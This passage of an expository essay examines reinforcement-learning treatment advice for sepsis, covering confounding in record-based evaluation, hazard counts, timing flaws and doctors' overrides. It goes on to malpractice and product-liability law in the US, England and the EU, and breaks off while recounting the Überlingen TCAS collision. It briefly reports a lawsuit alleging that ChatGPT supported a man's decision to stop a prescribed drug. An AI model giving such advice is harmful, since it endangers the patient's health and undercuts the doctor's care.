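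Those results depend on the assumption that patients in the same recorded state really are alike. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but doctors can see at the bedside that 200 of them are severely ill. The doctors give most of the severely ill patients a lot of fluid and most of the others only a little. Suppose also that the amount of fluid makes no difference to survival.

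| | Low fluid | High fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Milder cases (10% die) | 600 patients, 60 deaths | 200 patients, 20 deaths |
| Severe cases (50% die) | 50 patients, 25 deaths | 150 patients, 75 deaths |
| All | 650 patients, 85 deaths (13.1%) | 350 patients, 95 deaths (27.1%) |

The estimated mortality for a policy of giving every patient little fluid would come from the 650 patients who received little fluid, and would be 13.1%. The true figure would be 18%, the same as under the doctors, so the policy would appear to save about 49 lives per 1,000 when it would save none. Statisticians call this confounding, and a larger database does not remove it.

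The data available for evaluating a policy from records also shrinks quickly as the policy departs further from practice. The average patient in the AI Clinician's records had about 14 steps. If doctors agreed with the program half the time, independently at each step, only one patient in about 16,000 would have a record that matched the program's advice throughout. Among 79,073 admissions, that is about five patients. Researchers can count partial matches, but the estimate still rests mainly on patients whose doctors happened to do what the program would have done.

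In the sharpest published criticism, Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the model and found that, by this kind of evaluation, a policy of giving no drugs usually outperformed the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues reply that the comparison is unfair, because evaluating the no-drug policy this way discards every patient who received a drug and leaves the healthiest. They add that the same distortion can't explain the AI Clinician's score, since the system recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

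The reply does show that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to withhold treatment. But it also concedes that the method can rate an absurd policy above ordinary care, and a policy can benefit from confounding without resembling the no-drug policy. Other parts of the critique were weaker. Jeter and colleagues used 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and they relied partly on the record of a single patient whose doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours.

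Komorowski and colleagues also report checking their model of how patients move between states by using it to simulate 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' own treatment. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. This is good evidence that the model reproduces what happens under doctors' usual treatment, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if they treated patients differently.

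*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* repeats an estimate that models of this kind could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%. That would be an extraordinary gain in a field where, according to the 2018 study, 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new treatments had all failed. An estimate that large is more likely to reflect a problem with the evaluation than an effective treatment that doctors had overlooked.

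A randomised trial avoids confounding because chance, not a doctor's impression of the patient, decides who gets which treatment. Clinicians writing on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, which collects comments on new medical research, discuss a large trial that compared early vasopressors and restricted fluid, which is close to what the AI Clinician tends to recommend, with later vasopressors and more fluid. The trial found no difference in mortality after 90 days. This counts against shifting all patients towards vasopressors, but it doesn't test whether the AI Clinician picks the right patients for them, which was the purpose of its 750 states.

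### Checking for hazards, and a flaw in the timing

Even if nobody can measure whether unusual advice is right, it may be possible to check that it isn't plainly dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried this with the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They defined four hazards in advance, using expert opinion and published research, then counted how often doctors' decisions and the program's advice met those definitions across 984,269 decision points in past records.

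| Hazard | Decision points where it could arise | Share where doctors chose it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite very low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

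Doctors made one of the four hazardous choices 21,489 times, and the original AI Clinician did so 20,079 times. The program did better on every hazard except the third in the table, where there was no significant difference. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, which reduced its total to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total.

This kind of test has the advantage of judging a recommendation by a rule written beforehand, without guessing what would have happened to the patient. But the rule may be wrong. Doctors left very low blood pressure largely untreated over half the time, and Festor and colleagues suggest that they may have been tolerating it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The improvement is also modest, given that the researchers had penalised the program for exactly these choices, and they measured it on the training data.

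The study's estimates of overall value are harder to believe. The original program scored 99.5 points, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. If the scale was the same as in 2018, these scores would mean that almost nobody died under the original program and that roughly half of the doctors' patients died, neither of which is plausible for sepsis. The count of hazardous choices is more useful because it doesn't depend on these estimates.

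A flaw identified in 2026 concerns the models' time steps. Doctors may change a dose three times in an hour when a patient is deteriorating and then leave it alone overnight, but most of these models divide the records into regular intervals. The AI Clinician, for example, treated the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour period as one decision. A patient whose blood pressure fell after a doctor reduced the dose can then look the same as one whose blood pressure fell first and whose doctor responded by raising the dose.

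*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* concludes from a simulated trial that a model trained on regular intervals may adapt badly when decisions come at unpredictable times. A dose that is right if someone will review it in four hours may be too high if the next review comes after nine. The usual evaluation from records cannot detect this fault, because researchers cut the test records into the same regular intervals as the training records. A model with this fault could therefore pass every retrospective test and go on to a clinical trial.

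Komorowski and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2019 that four-hour steps were "quite coarse". In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and got the best and most stable results with one or two. Shorter steps probably help, but they are still regular, and Sun also evaluated the models from records. Keeping the natural intervals between decisions, as recommended in the simulated trial, addresses the cause.

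### Would a doctor stop bad advice?

Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and they meant any later version to advise a doctor who makes the final decision. Habli and colleagues think this arrangement creates a dilemma, even though it appears to settle who answers for the treatment. The advice adds little if doctors work out their own answer every time, but if they accept it without doing so, they have neither the control nor the understanding that would make it fair to hold them responsible for it.

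In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) studied how 38 intensive-care doctors responded to treatment recommendations in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. In each trial, the doctor examined the patient and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw a recommendation on a screen and prescribed again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

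The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real system's output, with four safe and two unsafe ones for each doctor. They told the doctors that the software had done well on past records. The unsafe recommendations were extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and leaking heart valves.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation themselves. The researchers assume that the senior colleague would have rejected it, which is likely but untested. At the 83% rate, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

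Doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44, so roughly two in five of the recommendations they stopped were safe. That proportion would be much higher on a real ward if unsafe advice were rarer there. If one recommendation in 20 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, about 87% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe.

The explanations didn't obviously help. The screen showed four kinds, including the measurements that had mattered most and the past cases that had most influenced the advice. Eye-tracking glasses worked properly for 19 of the doctors, who looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. But they didn't look more at the explanations, or go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. They seem to have rejected unsafe doses simply because they looked strange. With so few doctors, the study could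 have missed a modest effect.

Requests for a senior or second opinion rose from 40% before doctors saw any advice to 57% after unsafe advice, and junior doctors asked far more often than senior ones. In one of the unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to change each doctor's mind, but only two of the 38, both junior, switched from stopping the advice to accepting it.

For surprising decisions, the main limitation is how the study defined "unsafe". The researchers chose doses that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and a panel of specialists confirmed the choice. The experiment therefore measured whether doctors reject what other doctors would reject. A surprising but correct recommendation would have looked unsafe by this standard, and a doctor who stopped it would have counted as a success. Festor and colleagues call this problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system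 that improves on current care must sometimes depart from it, and its users have to tell the better departures from the harmful ones, possibly without an explanation.

A newer experiment has the same problem. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) places possible treatments on a two-dimensional grid, has experts rate the quality of each cell, and counts the highest-rated cell as the optimal decision. This gives more detail than classing treatments as safe or unsafe, and it is a sensible way to study whether advice pulls doctors towards particular treatments. But a good treatment can't score well if the experts have failed to recognise its value.

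### When to start vasopressin

The next prominent system addressed the narrower question of when to add vasopressin in septic shock, and a randomised trial is now testing an approach close to the one it recommended. The usual first vasopressor is norepinephrine, also called noradrenaline. If it isn't enough, doctors can add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels by a different route. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, 2026) reports that guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. That range is based on expert practice rather than trials.

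Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a reinforcement-learning model on the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. The model's only decision each hour was whether to start vasopressin. The researchers then applied it to 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The study, known as OVISS, found that the model would have started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms, compared with 0.37 for the doctors. The model would have given the drug to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%.

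Some specialists would not have found the lower dose very surprising. It is just below the guideline range, and doctors in an earlier trial, VANISH, started vasopressin at a median of about 0.16. The 87% figure departs much further from ordinary care.

Patients whose treatment agreed with the model had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). For a patient with a 40% risk of death, that would mean a risk of about 35%. The researchers took confounding more seriously than the AI Clinician study had, and calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result away. It would need an association of about 1.46 with both agreement and mortality, which is a fairly weak association. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, list several things missing from the data, including antibiotics and whether doctors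 had brought the source of infection under control. Hospitals that give vasopressin promptly may well give antibiotics promptly too.

The result also depended on how the researchers built the model. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. According to *OVISS*, an appraisal on The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive-care research, the original reward deducted 20 points for death, added 1 for each hour of survival, and added between 1 and 3 for improvements in blood pressure, organ function and other measurements. If only death and hours survived are counted, a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours scored the same as one who died there after 44. Murray and colleagues add that small rewards can accumulate over many hours until they outweigh the penalty for death.

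Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest several reasons why earlier vasopressin might work. Patients in septic shock often have too little of the hormone, and it may help the kidneys and reduce the need for norepinephrine. These ideas are plausible, but, like the professionals' account of move 37, they came from people who already knew what the program had chosen. The researchers also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention from staff, in which case the drug itself might account for little of the benefit.

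Other analyses of patient records don't clearly support the finding. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used two of the same databases to compare patients who received vasopressin soon after going into shock with patients who received norepinephrine alone. In the larger database, the adjusted difference in mortality was 1.6 percentage points in favour of norepinephrine alone, with a confidence interval from 7.8 points in favour of vasopressin to 5.5 against it. The patients given vasopressin were much sicker at the start, on more than twice the dose of vasopressors. OVISS examined a slightly different question, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but the comparison shows how much results depend on the method when the data come from ordinary care.

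Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, thinks OVISS shows that earlier vasopressin leads to better outcomes, but not that reinforcement learning decides better than clinicians. She is right about reinforcement learning, but the records are not enough to show that earlier vasopressin improves outcomes.

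The VASSPR trial should provide better evidence. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between two strategies. Under one, staff were to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Under the other, they were to wait until it reached 0.4. Each hospital's first strategy was chosen at random, and doctors could depart from the strategy for individual patients. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Enrolment began in February 2024 and was due to close at the end of July 2025. BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, gives 31 July 2026 as the completion date for the main data, but results do not appear to have been published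 yet.

The trial's result may not settle the matter. The researchers expected about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. Only about 70% of those patients were likely to reach the lower threshold, and the researchers put mortality in that group at 40%. If earlier vasopressin helped them as much as the OVISS odds ratio suggests, mortality across the whole trial would fall by only about 3.5 percentage points, and a trial of this size would more likely than not fail to detect it. A result with no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence against OVISS.

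A clear benefit from the lower threshold would support giving vasopressin earlier, but VASSPR is not testing the OVISS model. Its staff follow a fixed threshold, whereas the model uses more than a dozen measurements every hour. To find out whether the model's more surprising recommendations are worth following, researchers would have to randomise patients between the model and a simple rule, and separately analyse the cases where their recommendations differ.

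## Malpractice law when a machine recommends unusual treatment

A doctor who follows a program's unusual advice may have to defend that decision in court before any clinical trial has shown whether the advice was good. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard of care is the treatment a competent doctor in the same specialty would give, so it depends largely on what doctors already do. This makes the decision to follow unusual advice harder to defend, even when the advice is right.

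### Eight ways a recommendation can turn out

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, examined what this rule means for doctors who use AI. In their later version of the example, a patient has chronic migraines. The standard treatment, "Oldrug", has moderate side effects. Observational studies suggest that "Newdrug", a cancer drug, may greatly reduce migraines. Its side effects can be severe, however, so current practice discourages using it for migraines. A program recommends one of the two drugs, and the doctor must decide which to prescribe. For simplicity, the example assumes that one drug would heal this patient and the other would injure her.

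| Program recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient receives | Result | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldrug | Right | Follows it | Oldrug | Healed | No |
| Oldrug | Right | Rejects it | Newdrug | Injured | Yes |
| Oldrug | Wrong | Follows it | Oldrug | Injured | No |
| Oldrug | Wrong | Rejects it | Newdrug | Healed | No |
| Newdrug | Right | Follows it | Newdrug | Healed | No |
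| Newdrug | Right | Rejects it | Oldrug | Injured | No |
| Newdrug | Wrong | Follows it | Newdrug | Injured | Yes |
| Newdrug | Wrong | Rejects it | Oldrug | Healed | No |

Four of the patients come to harm, and the doctor is probably liable for the two who received Newdrug. The program's advice does not change the answer in any row.

If a doctor rejects a correct recommendation of Newdrug and her patient suffers an injury that Newdrug would have prevented, the patient will normally lose a malpractice suit because Oldrug was standard care. If nobody disputes that, a judge can end the case before a jury hears it. The doctor would keep some protection even if most of her colleagues began to follow such programs, since American courts usually accept the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession.

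The doctor who follows a mistaken recommendation of Newdrug has a much weaker defense, because she gave a treatment that competent doctors avoid and it injured the patient. The program's recommendation helps her only if following the program has become accepted practice.

Suppose the program's recommendations of Newdrug are right 90% of the time. A doctor who follows one exposes her patient to a 10% risk of injury, compared with 90% if she prescribes Oldrug. But her risk of being liable for an injury is 10% if she follows the advice and zero if she doesn't. Even if the program were right 99% of the time, following its advice would still carry the greater legal risk. The only advice she can follow without adding to her legal risk is advice to give standard care, so the law encourages her to use the program only to confirm what she would have done anyway. Confirmation has some value, especially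 if it saves time, but a doctor who uses the program only for that gets no benefit from recommendations that are both surprising and correct.

The incentive is weaker in practice than this arithmetic suggests, because doctors care about their patients and carry insurance. The legal standard may also be changing. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) reports that the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a new account of malpractice in 2024. The new account relies less on custom and invites courts to consider evidence-based guidelines even where common practice falls short of them. This change would probably help doctors who follow a program before it hurt doctors who ignore one, because older practices stay protected as long as a respectable minority of doctors still follows them.

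### How people acting as jurors judge the doctor

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether ordinary people judge doctors in this way. They recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved program to recommend drug doses. The program recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, and the four versions correspond to the four injuries in the migraine example.

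Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions about the story, which left 1,356.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The table compares the average ratings with the doctor's position under traditional American law.

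| Advice and response | Traditional law | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Protected | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual, accepted | Exposed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual, rejected | Protected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | Exposed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, on a scale that ends at 7.)

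The important comparison is between the middle two rows. Under traditional law, the doctor who accepted unusual advice should fare much worse than the one who rejected it. Among the Americans surveyed in 2020, she fared slightly better. In 2023 there was no significant difference in any of the three groups. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people give a doctor credit both for providing standard care and for following the program's advice, so a doctor who receives unusual advice gets some credit whether she accepts or rejects it.

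The German doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. These doctors rated accepting unusual advice about as highly as accepting standard advice. But they were more lenient than the public, and all came from four academic hospitals, so they may not be typical of court experts.

Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a successful replication. The four ratings came in the same order, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two studies recruited people through different survey companies, so it's hard to say whether attitudes had changed.

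The design also leaves it unclear why participants disliked doctors rejecting the program's advice. Every patient came to harm, so participants knew that the program had recommended the wrong dose when the doctor accepted its advice and the better dose when the doctor rejected it. The low ratings for rejection may reflect outcome bias more than respect for AI, and a version in which a human colleague gave the advice would help separate the two. This matters less for predicting verdicts, because real jurors also hear only about patients who came to harm.

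A bigger obstacle to predicting verdicts is that these ratings came from individuals. Jurors hear opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. Most cases settle before reaching a jury, but the settlement depends partly on what both sides think a jury would do.

### When the program sees what the radiologist missed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which a Brown group led by Michael Bernstein asked more than 1,300 people to judge two radiology cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, and 50% did so when an AI program had also missed the bleed. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports that 72.9% did so when the program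 had found it. In the second case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the program had flagged the cancer.

Learning about the program's errors made participants more lenient toward the doctor. When the program had also missed the bleed, and participants were told how often the scans it cleared turned out to be abnormal, only a third sided with the patient.

There is good reason to give jurors such figures, but the rate at which radiologists are right when they overrule a program would be more useful than overall error rates. Suppose that radiologists overrule a program's warnings 1,000 times and are right 950 times. Only the other 50 patients can complain of a missed abnormality, so every jury hearing such a complaint will see a radiologist who overruled a correct warning. To judge whether that decision was reasonable, jurors need to know that radiologists who overrule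 the program are right 95% of the time.

How the radiologist used the program also affected the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same group, in which 282 people judged the missed brain bleed again. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, after the program had flagged it. The figure was 53% when she read it both before and after seeing the warning, although she reached the same wrong conclusion. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the program misses the abnormality.

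Bernstein worries that radiologists will protect themselves by ordering unnecessary scans. In the migraine problem, the law instead encourages doctors to ignore the program. Both can happen because a radiologist can respond to a surprising warning with another scan, which is usually within standard care, while a doctor who receives a surprising treatment recommendation often has no such cautious way to act on it.

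### What courts have decided so far

No reported decision seems to have involved a doctor in the position of either one in the migraine example. In October 2025, an executive at The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that there was no documented American malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim. Bettelheim found precedents still scarce in November 2026, the month the American Medical Association called for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients.

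The closest cases are against companies. Tangermann's *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim* describes two suits against Acclarent, whose TruDi system shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Both patients had strokes after sinus operations, and they allege that the system was unreliable. Acclarent denies the claims, and its parent company says no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries. An Arabic article in Asharq Al-Awsat, *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*, reports that a Texas appeals court refused a request from Acclarent on 21 September 2026 in a dispute over redacted documents. It also reports that in March a federal court in Minnesota ordered the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over some documents about an algorithm that allegedly influenced decisions to stop paying for care.

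Neither ruling decides who was at fault. Both may still matter in cases about surprising decisions, because a company's test records are often the only evidence of how a system performed when it disagreed with doctors.

In another pending case, the patient got advice directly from the program, not through a doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that a Washington state man is suing OpenAI over advice about his medication. He alleges that ChatGPT supported his decision not to take a prescribed drug, although his complaint acknowledges that it sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders.

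### England: a responsible body of opinion

English courts also begin with professional practice. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that Bolam (1957) established that a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion. Bolitho (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A judge can therefore reject a common practice that new research has made indefensible, which gives a patient whose doctor ignored good advice at least an argument for negligence.

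Berz thinks a claim that a doctor should have followed an AI's advice should seldom succeed on statistics alone. She finds that English doctors have no general duty to follow AI. In her view, such a duty could arise only if regulators had approved the program, a body such as NICE (which issues treatment guidance for the health service in England) had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why the program made its recommendation. A doctor who then departed from the advice would have to give a reason.

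She argues that a program that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient. That is true, but drug trials and clinical guidelines also rest on averages. Her stronger point is that medicines have to meet clear standards of evidence before doctors rely on them, while the standards for AI are less developed.

Requiring doctors to understand the advice creates a problem for surprising recommendations. The AI Clinician's developers, for example, could not explain its advice for an individual patient. Under Berz's approach, a doctor could reject any recommendation that nobody can explain, including the correct ones, without risking liability. This is reasonable while the evidence for such programs remains poor, but it would be harder to defend if a randomised trial showed that patients did better when doctors followed the unexplained advice.

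According to Berz, a doctor who follows an endorsed program is normally acting reasonably, but she may need to investigate further if the advice conflicts with other signs or a mistake would be serious. If an examination, scan or laboratory test supports the program's conclusion, she can rely on it even without knowing how the program reached it. Such checks work well for a suspected tumour but help little with a vasopressor dose in sepsis, because no test can confirm in advance that the dose is right.

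Berz also expects records to become important. English judges sometimes draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In one case, an employer had not taken compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the injured worker's evidence more favourably. Berz argues that courts could treat missing records of AI advice similarly. Doctors would then have a reason to write down, at the time of the decision, why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. That record is better evidence than an explanation they give after the patient has come to harm.

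Doctors' fear of liability may fade as they use a system. Radiologists interviewed for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* were wary at first of disagreeing with a program that read chest X-rays in a British hospital, but they soon became comfortable overruling it.

### Can a developer foresee a surprise?

A patient who cannot win against the doctor may sue the company that made the program. American courts have mostly hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software, reasoning that it only advises and a doctor decides. A related rule, the learned intermediary doctrine, generally lets a drug manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) argues that the doctrine works differently when a chatbot advises patients directly. Companies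 can also accept liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics, which makes a program that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, carries malpractice insurance for the program and assumes liability for injuries the program causes.

If the patient claims that the developer was negligent, foreseeability becomes an issue, meaning whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the kind of event that occurred. A program called C-Path (Computational Pathologist) has become a standard example of why learning systems might make this question hard to answer.

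In 2011, a team based mainly at Stanford University used a program called C-Path to predict the survival of patients with breast cancer from microscope images of their tumours. Pathologists grade these tumours by examining features of the cancer cells, including their arrangement, the appearance of their nuclei and how many are dividing. C-Path measured 6,642 features of the cancer cells and the stroma, the supporting tissue around them. It learned which features were associated with survival from 248 Dutch patients, and its scores also predicted survival among 328 patients in Vancouver. Features of the stroma were more strongly associated with survival than features of the cancer cells.

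This finding surprised pathologists who graded tumours, though probably not every cancer biologist, since some were already studying the stroma. The test on patients from another hospital is good evidence that the program was right.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in 2016 that discoveries like this one are hard to fit into the legal idea of foreseeable behaviour. C-Path's designers did not program it to focus on the stroma and could not have known that it would. Scherer suggested that a court might treat what a system learns after it leaves its designers as a new cause of the harm, which would break the legal connection between the designers and the harm and might leave the victim with nobody to sue.

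C-Path illustrates only part of this argument. It produced a surprising finding, but it harmed nobody, and researchers tested the finding before any doctor used it to choose a treatment.

There is also a good reply to Scherer. A company that builds a machine to find answers that experts have missed should expect surprising answers. It cannot predict each one, but it can predict that some will be wrong and that a doctor may act on them. That is usually enough for courts because, as Berz points out, a claimant need only show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact course. In a Scottish case she cites, Hughes v Lord Advocate, workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole and a boy was burned when one exploded. Burns from a lamp were foreseeable even though the explosion was not. For a program that recommends doses, the foreseeable harm is injury from a wrong dose, however novel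 the program's reasoning.

The reply does not show that the developer was negligent. A risk can be foreseeable but so small that a reasonable person would accept it, and Berz allows that an entirely new kind of failure may be unforeseeable, especially soon after a program's release. The patient must still show that the developer should have acted differently, for example by testing the program separately on cases where it disagreed with doctors. But surprise alone is a poor defence. The legal test is also easier to satisfy than Matthias's condition that a person must have known the relevant facts, so a developer can be liable even where Matthias would find a responsibility gap.

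### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union has taken much the same approach in legislation. Its revised 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

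The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or online, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

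A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Under the new rules, this defence fails if the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence. The maker of a sepsis program might use it for the flaw in regular time steps, which researchers described in detail only in 2026. However, the AI Clinician's developers had called four-hour steps coarse seven years earlier, and the maker would have to explain this.

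The directive also makes complex products easier to challenge. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

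Member states must bring these rules into force through national laws by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, patients generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. National negligence law still governs claims against doctors, and the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove.

Even with the presumptions, a patient harmed by unusual advice may struggle to show that a defect is likely, because surprising recommendations that are generally better than doctors' alternatives will still turn out badly for some patients. If the manufacturer kept a record of earlier disagreements between the program and doctors, the patient could obtain it through a disclosure order, and it might show whether the program's recommendations were generally better.

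## Collision warnings that contradict air traffic controllers

A doctor who rejects a program's unusual advice and gives standard care is usually safe from a lawsuit, but airline pilots have much less freedom. When the cockpit collision warning system issues an instruction to climb or descend, international rules require pilots to comply even if an air traffic controller is telling them to do the opposite. The rule dates from 2003. The year before, two aircraft had collided over Überlingen in southern Germany when one crew followed the controller and the other followed the warning system.

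### How two aircraft agree on opposite manoeuvres

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence when controllers and pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It is a decision-support system because a pilot has to fly the manoeuvre, but the pilot has only about five seconds to respond. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German air accident investigators' account of the collision, explains how TCAS works.

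A TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The unit calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes and its bearing from a directional antenna. Once a second it recalculates the time left until each aircraft is closest. At cruising height it warns the crew about traffic when roughly 48 seconds remain. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction that may tell the crew to climb or descend but never to turn. At Überlingen the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart when the advisories came, closing at about 710 knots, which left 36 seconds.

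If both aircraft carry TCAS, the units exchange their choices over a data link, so that one crew climbs and the other descends. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) explains that if both units pick the same direction simultaneously, one of them reverses. Where possible, the units also avoid sending the aircraft through each other's altitude. One of the Überlingen aircraft was about 50 feet higher, so its crew got "climb" and the lower crew got "descend".

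TCAS does not take controllers' instructions into account. In 2002, a controller could learn of a TCAS advisory only if a pilot reported it by radio.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were under the control of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, in Zurich. (The times below are in UTC, two hours behind local time.)

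One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace. His colleague had gone to rest at about 21:15, an arrangement that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the computers, so his screen could not show the usual visual warning of a coming conflict. They had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup system was faulty.

At 21:26 the controller cleared the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet. At 21:30 the Tupolev's crew reported that they were also at 36,000 feet, but he did not notice the conflict. A delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen, and he had to guide it from a second screen on a second frequency. He tried seven times to telephone the airport. At 21:33:24 an automatic alert warned controllers in Karlsruhe, across the German border, who tried eleven times to telephone him.

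To keep the required separation, he needed to send the Tupolev down by 21:33:49. He did so a minute later.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | Level at 36,000 feet |
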